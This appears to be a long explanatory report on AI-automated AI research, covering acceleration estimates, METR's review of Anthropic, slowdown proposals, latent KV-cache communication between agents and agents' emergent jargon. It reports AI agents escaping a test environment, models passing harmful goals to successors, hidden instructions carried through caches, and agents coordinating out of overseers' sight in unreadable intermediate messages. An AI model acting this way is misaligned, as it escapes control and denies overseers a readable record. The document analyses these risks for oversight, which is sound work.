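Chan and colleagues test whether a 1% gain in software efficiency raises the rate of further gains by more than 1%. The gain affects that rate directly, because past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder. It also affects the rate through AI, because more efficient software yields more capable models, which do more research. In their averages for full automation, the direct effect is −0.01% and the effect through AI is 1.40%, a total of 1.39%. The effect through AI is smaller while people still do much of the work.

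Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, for acceleration to be self-sustaining, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% a point since companies began to use coding agents. Over 14 points, roughly a year's progress, productivity would rise to about 3.3 times its starting level at 9% a point, and to about 7 times at 15%. The feedback loop was therefore probably not self-sustaining, but they saw signs that it was getting stronger. In their METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

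Progress can be fast without passing this test, because companies keep adding chips and staff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to others that more than replace it. The number could rise above 1 before anyone noticed AI research accelerating, and research could also accelerate while the number was still too low.

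### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic reports that its AI systems did 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. It has acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The increase could still mean only a modest speed-up. If that 26% of the work had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger because AI also helps with much of the remaining work.

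Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

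METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. In November, it concluded that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

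This is the best outside evidence so far that the loop is speeding up progress, and it makes the August statement look out of date. But it is weak evidence of how large the effect is. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tasks had clear answers, and much of the acceleration appears only in models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump and otherwise little change in pace.

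Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and METR collected the answers through informal polls and interviews. But the answers could be right even if overall progress only doubled, which would happen if AI made about 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. The newest model may also have arrived too late to affect the past year's results much.

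METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish took METR's report to mean that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The calculation with r requires full automation, which has not happened.

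The energy writer and futurist Ramez Naam was sceptical before METR's results came out. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which would be hard to explain if the loop were already strong. OpenAI's later figures count against that reading, because they show its agents doubling their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours. They don't refute his broader doubt about the loop, since short tasks may be the part of research that AI automates first.

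Some commentators now expect superintelligence sooner than they did. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030, partly because of METR's findings, having previously expected it to take most of a decade. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of 25 interviews published in March, found researchers divided, with academics more sceptical than staff at leading AI companies. Those staff know more about unreleased systems but also have a financial interest in them.

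### Oversight of automated research

Chan and colleagues argue that automation could weaken oversight just when mistakes become more serious. People who no longer do the research have fewer chances to notice a problem, and may gradually lose the expertise to fix it. AI systems could do some of the checking, but nobody yet knows how to rely on them for it.

An AI system with harmful goals could also pass them on to its successor if it helps to prepare the successor's training data. Or it could escape its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems become much more important if those systems can build their own successors.

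*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* adds the problem of volume and offers an estimate of how much research output people would have to supervise. Even at the low end of Chan and colleagues' workforce estimate, if 4,000 people supervised 2 million automated researchers, each person would be responsible for the work of 500.

The speed of progress is itself a problem. If AI progressed ten times faster than it does today, a three-month safety review would span two and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), worries that AI capabilities could speed up relative to safety research, deliberation within companies and society's ability to respond. AI might speed up safety research too, which would help most where the safety work is also digital, as in computer security. Chan and colleagues contrast this with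 biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine, while a virus spreads by itself.

### Proposals to control the pace

Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how much AI research is automated. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so most of the research could be automated before outsiders know. Under the proposal, companies would report the extent of automation, the pace of progress, and how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The spending figures would also help settle the dispute about compute for experiments. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power stations.

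Other proposals would limit the growth itself. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the same paper, lists a speed limit on capabilities growth and the option to shut down high-stakes experiments. It recommends that governments prepare these measures in advance, because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow once an explosion had begun. It also warns that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favours.

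Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known call for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on the risks can keep up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express. On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that these include evaluators with "employee-like access", government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

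When r is above 1, progress speeds up because each cycle is shorter than the last. The waiting period sets a minimum length for each cycle. A wait of 60 days allows at most six generations a year, and a wait of 90 days allows at most four, however fast the research is. The waiting period does not limit how much better each generation can be. A company might also avoid the rule by improving an existing model many times without calling the result new, so the law would need to define "new model" carefully.

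Anthropic has begun a trial of a shorter wait, of 14 days, between training each new model and using it for research on the next one's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. That wait alone would still allow 26 generations a year, so for now it mainly gives people time to examine the model. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and security.

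The US government has preferred voluntary measures. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force. These measures might help catch unsafe practices, but they do not limit the rate of progress.

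### Objections and the problem of verification

Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, opposed the call to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). A company can delay a model when it finds a fault, but it loses ground to competitors that continue. Relying on companies to delay their own models is therefore least reliable when the race is closest.

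Amodei rejects a full pause. He argues that AI has great benefits, that companies can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Slowing AI research could also delay medical cures. The argument from competition is strongest against a country slowing down alone. It is weaker against an agreement between rivals, because a race also endangers the country in front. Chan and colleagues point out that a state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead might threaten or attack that rival first.

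Some critics think Amodei's proposals are far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic pushes other companies to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, whatever example it sets on safety.

An agreement to slow down would last only if each side could check that the others complied. Inspectors can find a large data centre and measure the power it uses, but what its chips are doing is much harder to tell, since the same chips can process customers' questions or run automated researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to fund research into verification now, so that the methods exist before anyone needs them.

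A speed limit also requires an agreed measure of speed. METR's estimates for one company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, so whether the company broke a limit of twice that pace would depend on the analysis. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, which are models before their later training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It would be simpler to calculate, but it would miss improvements from later training or better use of tools.

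It is hard to say when Anthropic has crossed its own thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has since also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration, according to Zvi's *AI #193*.

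METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR had far more access than most outsiders. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. Auditors who report confidentially to a government would avoid some of this problem, but rival governments would still have to decide whether to trust them.

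## How much machines can tell each other

Automated researchers can build on one another's results only if they share them. The expectation that machines will do this far faster than people is partly about how much information they can send, which researchers measure in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, such as heads or tails. Each further bit doubles the number of options, so 3 bits pick out one option in 8 and 10 bits pick out one in 1,024. Predictable messages carry fewer bits. If a friend nearly always orders coffee, you learn almost nothing from hearing that she ordered it again.

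### Speech, tokens and caches in bits

Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) found that people speak at an average of about 39 bits a second across 17 languages. The rate varied little between languages, because faster-spoken languages carry less information in each syllable. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated only about 10 bits a second for human behaviour in general, including typing. Part of the gap probably arises because Coupé's team allowed only for how well one syllable predicts the next, while someone following a conversation can predict much more.

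The example on the machine side is a large model with 80 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Its hidden states are lists of 8,192 numbers. Large models usually compute several keys and values for each token at each layer, and this one keeps 8 of each, with 128 numbers in every key and value. It stores each number in 16 bits.

| What the model passes on | Calculation | Bits for one token of text |
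|---|---|---|
| The token itself | log₂(128,000) | at most 17 |
| Its hidden state at one layer | 8,192 × 16 | 131,072 |
| Its part of the KV cache | 80 layers × 2 × 8 × 128 × 16 | 2,621,440 |

By this count, the cache holds about 150,000 times as much as the token. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of latent communication, similarly compares 15 to 17 bits for a token with over 40,000 for a hidden state. The second figure is conservative, because the survey assumes that a hidden state has at least 4,096 numbers of 32 bits each, or at least 131,072 bits in total.

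A model that writes 100 tokens a second sends at most 1,700 bits a second, about 44 times the rate of speech. The real rate is lower because many tokens are easy to predict from the ones before. If tokens carried 4 bits each on average, the model would send 400 bits a second, about ten times the rate of speech.

A cache for 1,000 tokens comes to 2.6 billion bits, or 328 megabytes, and the time it takes to send depends on the connection. Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack*, ran their experiments on a server that moves 450 gigabytes a second between its chips, which is fast enough to send this cache in under a millisecond. Over Wi-Fi at 300 megabits a second, the cache would take almost nine seconds, while the same 1,000 tokens as text would take under a millisecond. Sending whole caches is therefore practical mainly between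 models in the same data centre.

### Raw capacity and useful information

The size of a cache is only an upper limit on the information it carries. Similarly, a scanned page can take up millions of bits even if its only words are "see you at six".

The useful amount is often far below that limit, because a model computes its cache from text by a fixed calculation. Suppose a model reads a report of 1,000 tokens, which contains at most 17,000 bits. Another copy with the same weights can rebuild all 2.6 billion bits of the cache from the report, so sending the cache gives it no more information than sending the report. Sending the cache does let the second copy skip processing the report, which can save a lot of computation when the report is long.

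Text usually loses information simply because agents send each other summaries. An agent that summarizes forty pages in 200 tokens has to leave out most of the content, possibly including the one fact the receiver needs. Liu's survey adds that a written token drops the alternatives the model considered. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 55% and "Lyon" 45%, then writes "Paris", the receiver does not learn that the probabilities were close. The sender could include the probabilities, but each extra token takes time.

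### Pooling what identical copies learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has made the best-known argument that machines share knowledge better than people do. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he argues that thousands of identical models can each learn from different data and then share what they learned by averaging their weight changes.

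Suppose two copies of a model both have a weight set to 0.50. The first copy reads chemistry papers, and its training would raise the weight by 0.06. The second reads court rulings, and its training would lower the weight by 0.02. The average change is +0.02, so both copies set the weight to 0.52. After doing this for every weight, each copy has some of what the other learned without reading the other's documents.

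People cannot do this, because no two brains have the same connections. In Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton describes teaching someone quantum mechanics as "a long, painful process". In the abstract for another talk, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he claims that averaging makes the copies "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in an interview transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits". A person speaking at 39 bits a second would need about 800 years to say that much.

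The trillion bits are again a raw capacity. If each copy has read a million tokens since the last exchange, it has taken in at most 17 million bits of text, so its trillion bits of weight changes can carry no more than 17 million bits of information about what it read. Sending the text itself would take far fewer bits, but every copy would then have to learn from all of it. With a thousand copies, averaging the weight changes lets each one do a thousandth of that work.

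Developers already use this method to train large models on many chips at once. In the simplest version, each copy computes one change from an equal amount of data, and the copies then average their changes. The result is exactly what a single model would get from learning on all the data in one step. This supports Hinton's explanation of why chatbots know so much more than any one person. It also means the thousand copies are one model in training, so we can infer little from them about how a thousand agents at work would coordinate.

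Averaging also requires models whose weights correspond. The five-billionth weight in one model has no counterpart in a model that another company trained separately, so averaging the two would ruin both. Even in identical copies, the weights stop corresponding if the copies learn separately for too long, so they have to be averaged often.

The largest limitation is that deployed models normally have fixed weights. According to Brown, Hinton said in 2023 that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it". That describes copies in training. If a deployed agent finds out that a server is down, other agents learn it only if someone or something tells them. The company could later train the model on what its agents found and update every copy, but this would take days or weeks. Hinton's argument would apply more directly to future models that keep changing their weights while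 they work.

*Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes natural language as almost the only channel between deployed agents. Latent communication is an attempt to give such agents a faster channel without changing their weights.

### How a model uses another model's cache

The simplest case is two agents running on identical copies of one model. Suppose agent A has read a 1,000-token contract and agent B has to answer a question about it. A's copy has a KV cache for the contract, and B's has one for its own 200-token instructions.

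*Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes how software joins the two caches. At each layer, the software places A's keys and values after B's, so B has 1,200 entries instead of 200. The keys also encode each token's position, so the software renumbers the contract's tokens to run from 201 to 1,200. B can then look things up in the contract as it writes its answer, much as if it had read it. The result is not quite the same as reading, because A computed its keys and values without B's instructions in its context.

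This works directly only when the models have the same weights. A query finds the right key because the same training shaped both. Using a different model's queries would be like looking up page numbers in the wrong book. Jin and colleagues therefore tested only agents that run on the same model.

Two different models need an adapter to share a cache. The adapter is a small network that translates one model's cache into the form the other uses. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called dense latent communication. It first removes the position information from the sender's keys. Because the two models may have different numbers of layers, it pairs each receiver layer with a sender layer at a similar relative depth. It then translates the keys and values with a separate small network for each group and restores the position information in the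 receiver's format.

The adapter learned in two phases. First, both models processed the same text, and the adapter learned to turn the sender's cache into the one the receiver had computed. Then it learned to produce caches from which the receiver gave correct answers. Training changed neither language model, but every new pair of models needs its own adapter.

Other methods differ in what they send. Cache-to-Cache, which Tianyu Fu and colleagues introduced in 2025, has both models read the same input and uses the sender's cache to adjust the receiver's, token by token. In LatentMAS, the sender also reasons without text, feeding its last hidden state back in as its next input instead of choosing a token. After several such steps, it passes on its whole cache. Interlat sends hidden states from the last layer and learns to compress them. Hidden states are smaller than caches but, according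 to Liu's survey, lack the keys a receiver needs to look back at earlier tokens.

### Accuracy and speed compared with text

Most of these experiments use very small models. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) tested Cache-to-Cache with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender and Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver, each with about half a billion weights. On multiple-choice school science questions, the receiver got 40% right alone, 49% with text messages and 54% with Cache-to-Cache. The 49% comes from the original Cache-to-Cache experiments. On a general-knowledge exam, the receiver got 35% alone, 41% with text and 43% with Cache-to-Cache. Random guessing would get about 25% on such tests.

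LatentMAS scored on average 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points higher than text-based communication on reasoning and programming tasks, and finished about four times as fast. Jin and colleagues report that their cache-sharing agents ran three to four times as fast as agents that exchange text, but took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as a single agent.

Cache-to-Cache cannot help when the models have read different things, which is the usual reason for agents to talk. Latent Cache Flow removes this restriction. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu tested it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They gave one of the paragraphs to each of two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, along with four irrelevant ones, and counted how often the receiver's answer matched the reference exactly:

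| What the receiver had | Exact matches | Time until it began to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own five paragraphs | 14.5% | 14 ms |
| All ten paragraphs | 16.8% | 18 ms |
| Its own five and a text message of up to 200 tokens | 20.5% | 410 ms |
| Its own five and a summary of the sender's cache | 25.3% | 48 ms |

Latent communication was 8.5 times as fast as text by this measure, and 5.3 times as fast when timed to the end of the answer. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because a receiver given every paragraph did worse than one given half of them and a cache summary. One likely reason is that Rossi, Raghunath and Wu trained the adapter on HotpotQA questions, so the adapter may have improved the receiver's ability to answer them as well as passing on facts. They acknowledge they cannot fully separate the two effects.

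Later work by Liu, Zhang and colleagues extends the result to more models. They tested their own method, XKV, on all nine pairings of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model, using five sets of questions that split the evidence between the sending and receiving models. XKV averaged 52.4 points, compared with 49.8 for Latent Cache Flow and 48.9 for text, and was 6.8 times as fast as text. Text still did best on one of the five sets.

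Chen and colleagues used larger models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. When both models saw the question, dense latent communication beat text in all six pairings on the three kinds of question it was trained on. On hard mathematics problems, it led by 6 to 22 percentage points. Results were mixed on tests it was not trained on, and text usually won on general knowledge and medicine.

They also hid the question from the receiver, so it had to answer from the sender's cache alone. On school arithmetic problems, it got 82% to 91% right, depending on the pairing, while a receiver given only a text message got 19% to 57%. Part of this gap comes from the design of the comparison. The cache covers every word of the question, while the text message evidently often left out something the receiver needed. The text-only receiver would have done much better if the sender had simply copied out the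 question.

In another of their tests, the text messages did contain everything. Two agents each read one of the documents needed for a HotpotQA question, and a third had to answer it. The third agent matched the reference answer 24% of the time when it received the full documents as text, and 56% when it received the other agents' caches. But it scored 36% when it got all the documents directly, without labels showing which agent had sent them, so a small change of layout moved the score by 12 points. The adapter had also trained on this task, while the text-reading model had not.

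All these tests show speed-ups of less than tenfold, although the cache is some 150,000 times the size of the text in raw bits. Both models still have to read their documents, and the receiver still has to write its answer. Machines also exchange text quickly already. A person reading 250 words a minute takes about 36 seconds to read a 200-token message. The two small Qwen models wrote and read theirs in 0.41 seconds, so in that test they had most of their speed advantage over people even when using text.

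### Whether the receiver uses the message

A higher score does not prove that one model passed information to the other. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it had by giving the receiver a question together with a cache that the sender had made for an unrelated question. If the receiver normally relies on the information in the sender's cache, its accuracy should fall.

When Wu and colleagues swapped the messages, the receiver's accuracy barely changed for Cache-to-Cache and LatentMAS. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the receiver's accuracy, and how many of those points were lost after the swap.

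| Method and test | Gain over the receiver alone | Loss when the message is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache, general knowledge | 12.29 | −0.47 |
| Cache-to-Cache, science facts | 13.40 | 0.00 |
| Cache-to-Cache, school science | 15.44 | 0.42 |
| LatentMAS, school science | 4.86 | 0.60 |

Cache-to-Cache did very slightly better on general knowledge with the wrong message than with the right one. Its adapter adjusts the receiver's cache whatever the sender has read, and these adjustments seem to make the receiver better at multiple-choice tests in general, which would make the sender almost unnecessary. LatentMAS needs no trained adapter, so its gain must have another source, perhaps the extra instructions or the extra steps of computation.

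A better-informed sender also made little difference. When Wu and colleagues replaced a Cache-to-Cache sender of 0.6 billion weights with larger ones of up to 8 billion, the sender's accuracy rose by about 30 points and the receiver's by 3.5. In dense latent communication, a sender that scored 4.5 points higher on its own raised the receiver's score by 0.8 points.

Wu and colleagues then built an interface that does depend on the message. In Draft-KV, the sender writes a draft answer and passes on only the keys and values it computed for that draft. With a sender of 8 billion weights and a receiver of half a billion, accuracy on the general-knowledge test was 78.0% with the right message, 36.4% with a wrong one, and 37.5% for the receiver alone. When they used a smaller sender and sent the keys and values for the question instead of the draft, swapping the messages again made almost no difference.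 This makes sense because the receiver had already read the question, so only the draft contained anything new.

Draft-KV shows that one model can pass useful content to another through a cache, but its advantages are modest. The sender alone scored 75.0%, three points below Draft-KV, and sending the same draft as text gave 72.1%. Because the sender has to write its draft token by token, the method also gives up most of the time that latent communication would save. When Wu and colleagues split the evidence between the models, Draft-KV beat text in all 14 combinations of models and questions, by 6.4 points on average. But in seven of the 14, one of the models scored higher than Draft-KV by working alone with its half of the evidence.

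The swapping test is a serious problem for results in which both models see the same question, which include most of the early ones. It does not undermine Chen and colleagues' results with the question hidden. An adapter alone could not enable a receiver to solve 90% of arithmetic problems hidden from it, so the problems must have reached it through the cache. Latent Cache Flow is an intermediate case because its receiver lacked half of the evidence, but nobody has reported how it performs when sent the wrong half.

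### How far caches compress

If most of a cache is redundant, software should be able to discard most of it without much loss, and several experiments confirm this. Latent Cache Flow replaces the sender's cache for five paragraphs with a summary the size of one token's cache.

Chen and colleagues deleted parts of a cache from Qwen3-4B, which has 288 groups of keys and values across all its layers. When the receiver could also see the question, keeping 10 groups gave 88.3% accuracy on school arithmetic, compared with 91.7% for all 288. When the receiver could not see the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups and recovered only when they kept more. The first result probably shows how little the receiver needed the cache, as in the swapping test. The second is a better guide to how much of a cache matters when it carries the whole message, and by that measure the cache's raw size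 is much less of an exaggeration.

Another approach is to keep only the tokens that matter for the receiver's task. Rossi and colleagues did this in CacheBack, where three agents each read at least 40,000 tokens of Wikipedia and a fourth answers a question that needs facts from all three. For Qwen3-8B, the full caches would come to about 18 gigabytes, compared with about a quarter of a megabyte for the same articles as text. In every task, the full caches left the receiver too little room to write an answer.

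In CacheBack, the receiver first sends its question to the three agents. Each agent's software places the question after the articles, measures which tokens the model attends to most when processing the question, and passes on only those tokens. When the agents passed on a quarter of the tokens, the receiver answered 55% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% when they wrote text reports, and a typical task took 192 seconds instead of 612. With 6% of the tokens, CacheBack was still faster and more accurate than text reports in all four model families. The test had only 50 questions, so the exact differences are uncertain.

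In a smaller trial, CacheBack kept 93% of the relevant evidence when it passed on one token in eight, but only 25% when it passed on one in 128.

Rossi and colleagues also found a more compact way to send what was left. Most of the chosen tokens come from the articles, so an agent can send the tokens themselves and let the receiver recompute their keys and values. This made the messages 75 times smaller than the compressed form they used in their main tests. Much of the "latent" message is then quoted from Wikipedia, and a large part of CacheBack's advantage may come from quoting the right passages instead of summarising them.

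### Deployed products and human readers

None of these papers names a deployed product that uses latent communication. Liu, Zhang and colleagues state in one passage that deployed systems coordinate "exclusively through natural language", but the examples they cite are research systems, and they do not report a survey of products. A company could also use latent communication privately. The method requires direct access to a model's internal states, which the company running a closed model has but its customers do not. Latent Cache Flow's developers have applied for a US patent, which shows commercial interest. Many AI services already store caches and reuse them when several requests begin with the same text. Liu's survey treats this as a separate practice, because it saves computation and does not replace a message.

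When agents write to each other, their supervisor has a record of what each one told the others. Liu's survey describes this record as both an audit log and a tool for finding faults. If one agent concludes that a supplier's invoice is fraudulent and sends a written message to another, which cancels the payment, the supervisor can read the accusation, check the reasons given and search the log for other mentions of that supplier. If the first agent passes on its cache instead, the supervisor has the invoice, the cancelled payment and the cache, which holds 2.6 million bits per token for the model in the first table. She cannot tell from these whether the first agent suspected fraud or misread a date.

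She would also miss mistakes in the numbers that would be obvious in text, such as a message about volcanoes paired with a question about tax law. In Wu and colleagues' tests with split evidence, giving the receiver a cache from the wrong question lowered its accuracy by 11 points on average compared with giving it no message.

Hidden instructions are another risk. Jin and colleagues inserted an extra instruction, to answer in Chinese, into the middle of long documents. Agents followed it 16% of the time when they received the material as text and 73% of the time when they received a cache. The researchers count the higher rate as a success, because the receiver missed less of what it was told. If an attacker had planted the instruction, the higher rate would be a failure, and there would be no readable message showing where the instruction came from. The method relies on a cache and its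 text having nearly the same effect on the receiver, so the size of the gap is puzzling and may partly reflect how the test was set up.

The methods differ in how much they leave for people to read. Draft-KV leaves a written draft, although the receiver may use information that the draft does not spell out. The smaller version of CacheBack leaves readable quotations. LatentMAS leaves nothing to read between the first agent's input and the last agent's answer. Researchers are developing tools that turn internal states into words, which might restore part of the record. Text can also be hard to understand when agents fill it with invented jargon.

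Liu's survey describes a compromise in which agents use text wherever people need to check the work, such as final answers and their justifications, and latent communication for all intermediate messages. This suits a company that wants speed, because most messages are intermediate. The weakness for oversight is that if agents coordinate on something their supervisors would forbid, they will do it in those intermediate messages, and the final answer may look normal.

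## How agents' shared language becomes hard to read

Agents that write to each other in ordinary text leave a record for their supervisors, but the record helps only if people can read it. Groups that work together coin their own words, and AI agents do so even when nobody tells them to. Baronchelli has spent twenty years studying how groups come to share words that nobody chose for them. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026), he does not find the agents' behavior surprising, because agents that meet repeatedly and remember earlier exchanges can save a lot of explaining by settling on common expressions.

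### The naming game

Baronchelli's main tool is the naming game, a simple model that he and his colleagues used in a 2006 paper. Two agents meet, and one says a name for an object, picking at random from its list of names or making one up if it has none. If the name isn't on the listener's list, the meeting fails and the listener adds it. If the name is on the list, the meeting succeeds and both agents delete every other name from their lists.

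Suppose four agents need a word for the folder where they leave finished work:

| Meeting | Name | Result | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A speaks to B | tray (new) | fails | tray | tray | – | – |
| 2. C speaks to D | bin (new) | fails | tray | tray | bin | bin |
| 3. A speaks to C | tray | fails | tray | tray | bin, tray | bin |
| 4. D speaks to B | bin | fails | tray | tray, bin | bin, tray | bin |
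| 5. B speaks to C | tray | succeeds | tray | tray | tray | bin |
| 6. A speaks to D | tray | fails | tray | tray | tray | bin, tray |
| 7. C speaks to D | tray | succeeds | tray | tray | tray | tray |

After the seventh meeting all four agents say "tray", and no further meeting can change that. The outcome depended heavily on the fifth meeting, when B had two names and picked one at random. If it had picked "bin", then B, C and D would all have had only "bin", unlike A. So knowing all the rules isn't enough to predict the word.

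If D were stubborn and always said "bin", all four agents would eventually say it, because that would be the only state further meetings could not change. In a large group, one stubborn agent has little effect, because anyone who picks up "bin" from it soon meets someone who still says "tray" and switches back. The stubborn minority has to be large enough for "bin" to spread faster than agents switch back.

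People behave much like the model. In 2015 Damon Centola and Baronchelli paired people up to name the same face and rewarded them when they chose the same name. Players saw their partner's choice but not the rest of the group's. One name spread to everybody when any two players could be paired, but different names could survive in different parts of the network when each player could meet only certain others.

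### Language models as players

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play a similar game. Each model's instructions included a history of the names chosen and points earned in its earlier rounds. The models again settled on shared names, although none could see the whole group. According to *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from City St George's, the results held for three versions of Meta's Llama and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

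The winning names were often predictable, unlike "tray" in the example. When the choice was between Q and M, the group settled on M in all 40 runs. Groups also chose X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24 of 40. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Some of these results may reflect preferences that each agent had from the start. When the agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they favoured A before they had played any rounds, and the groups agreed on A. In a simulation of the naming game with 24 agents, groups agreed sooner when the bias was stronger.

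The more troubling result is that a group could develop a bias that its members did not show individually. One possible cause is an uneven reaction to failure. Suppose agents with no history pick Q and M equally often, but after a failed meeting, agents that said Q switch 60% of the time and agents that said M switch 40% of the time. If 100 agents that said Q have just failed to match 100 that said M, 80 will say Q in the next round and 120 will say M. The preference for M grows from round to round, but testing a single agent without a history would not reveal it.

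In a final experiment, small committed groups of agents moved the whole population towards a new name. Baronchelli also describes later work in which changing the number of agents could strengthen a bias, create one, or reverse the individual agents' preference. A company therefore can't find out how its agents will talk as a group by testing one alone.

### Emergence World

Agents in the naming game have only one object to talk about. Emergence, a New York company, gave its agents much more to discuss. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests of agents resemble exams lasting minutes or hours, although real agents may run for weeks or months. They built simulated worlds in which agents can run that long.

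The language findings come from a second experiment, Emergence World 2, which the company reported in September 2026. It had eight worlds with ten agents each. Seven of the worlds each used a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the eighth mixed several. The agents voted, traded in their own currency, built reputations, read real news and had more than 120 tools. Most worlds ran for 16 days, but the one using xAI's Grok collapsed on the fourth day.

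Nobody asked the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. An agent would introduce a phrase, others would copy it, and soon they were all using it without explanation. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, gives counts for four of these phrases:

| Expression | World | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ledger remembers who" | Mistral | past actions stay on record and count for or against you | nearly 5,000 |
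| "cold read" | mixed | an independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |
| "name-first" | Claude | taking responsibility for a claim by putting your name to it | 1,065 |
| "clean null" | GPT | a confirmed absence of any signal, used as evidence | 863 |

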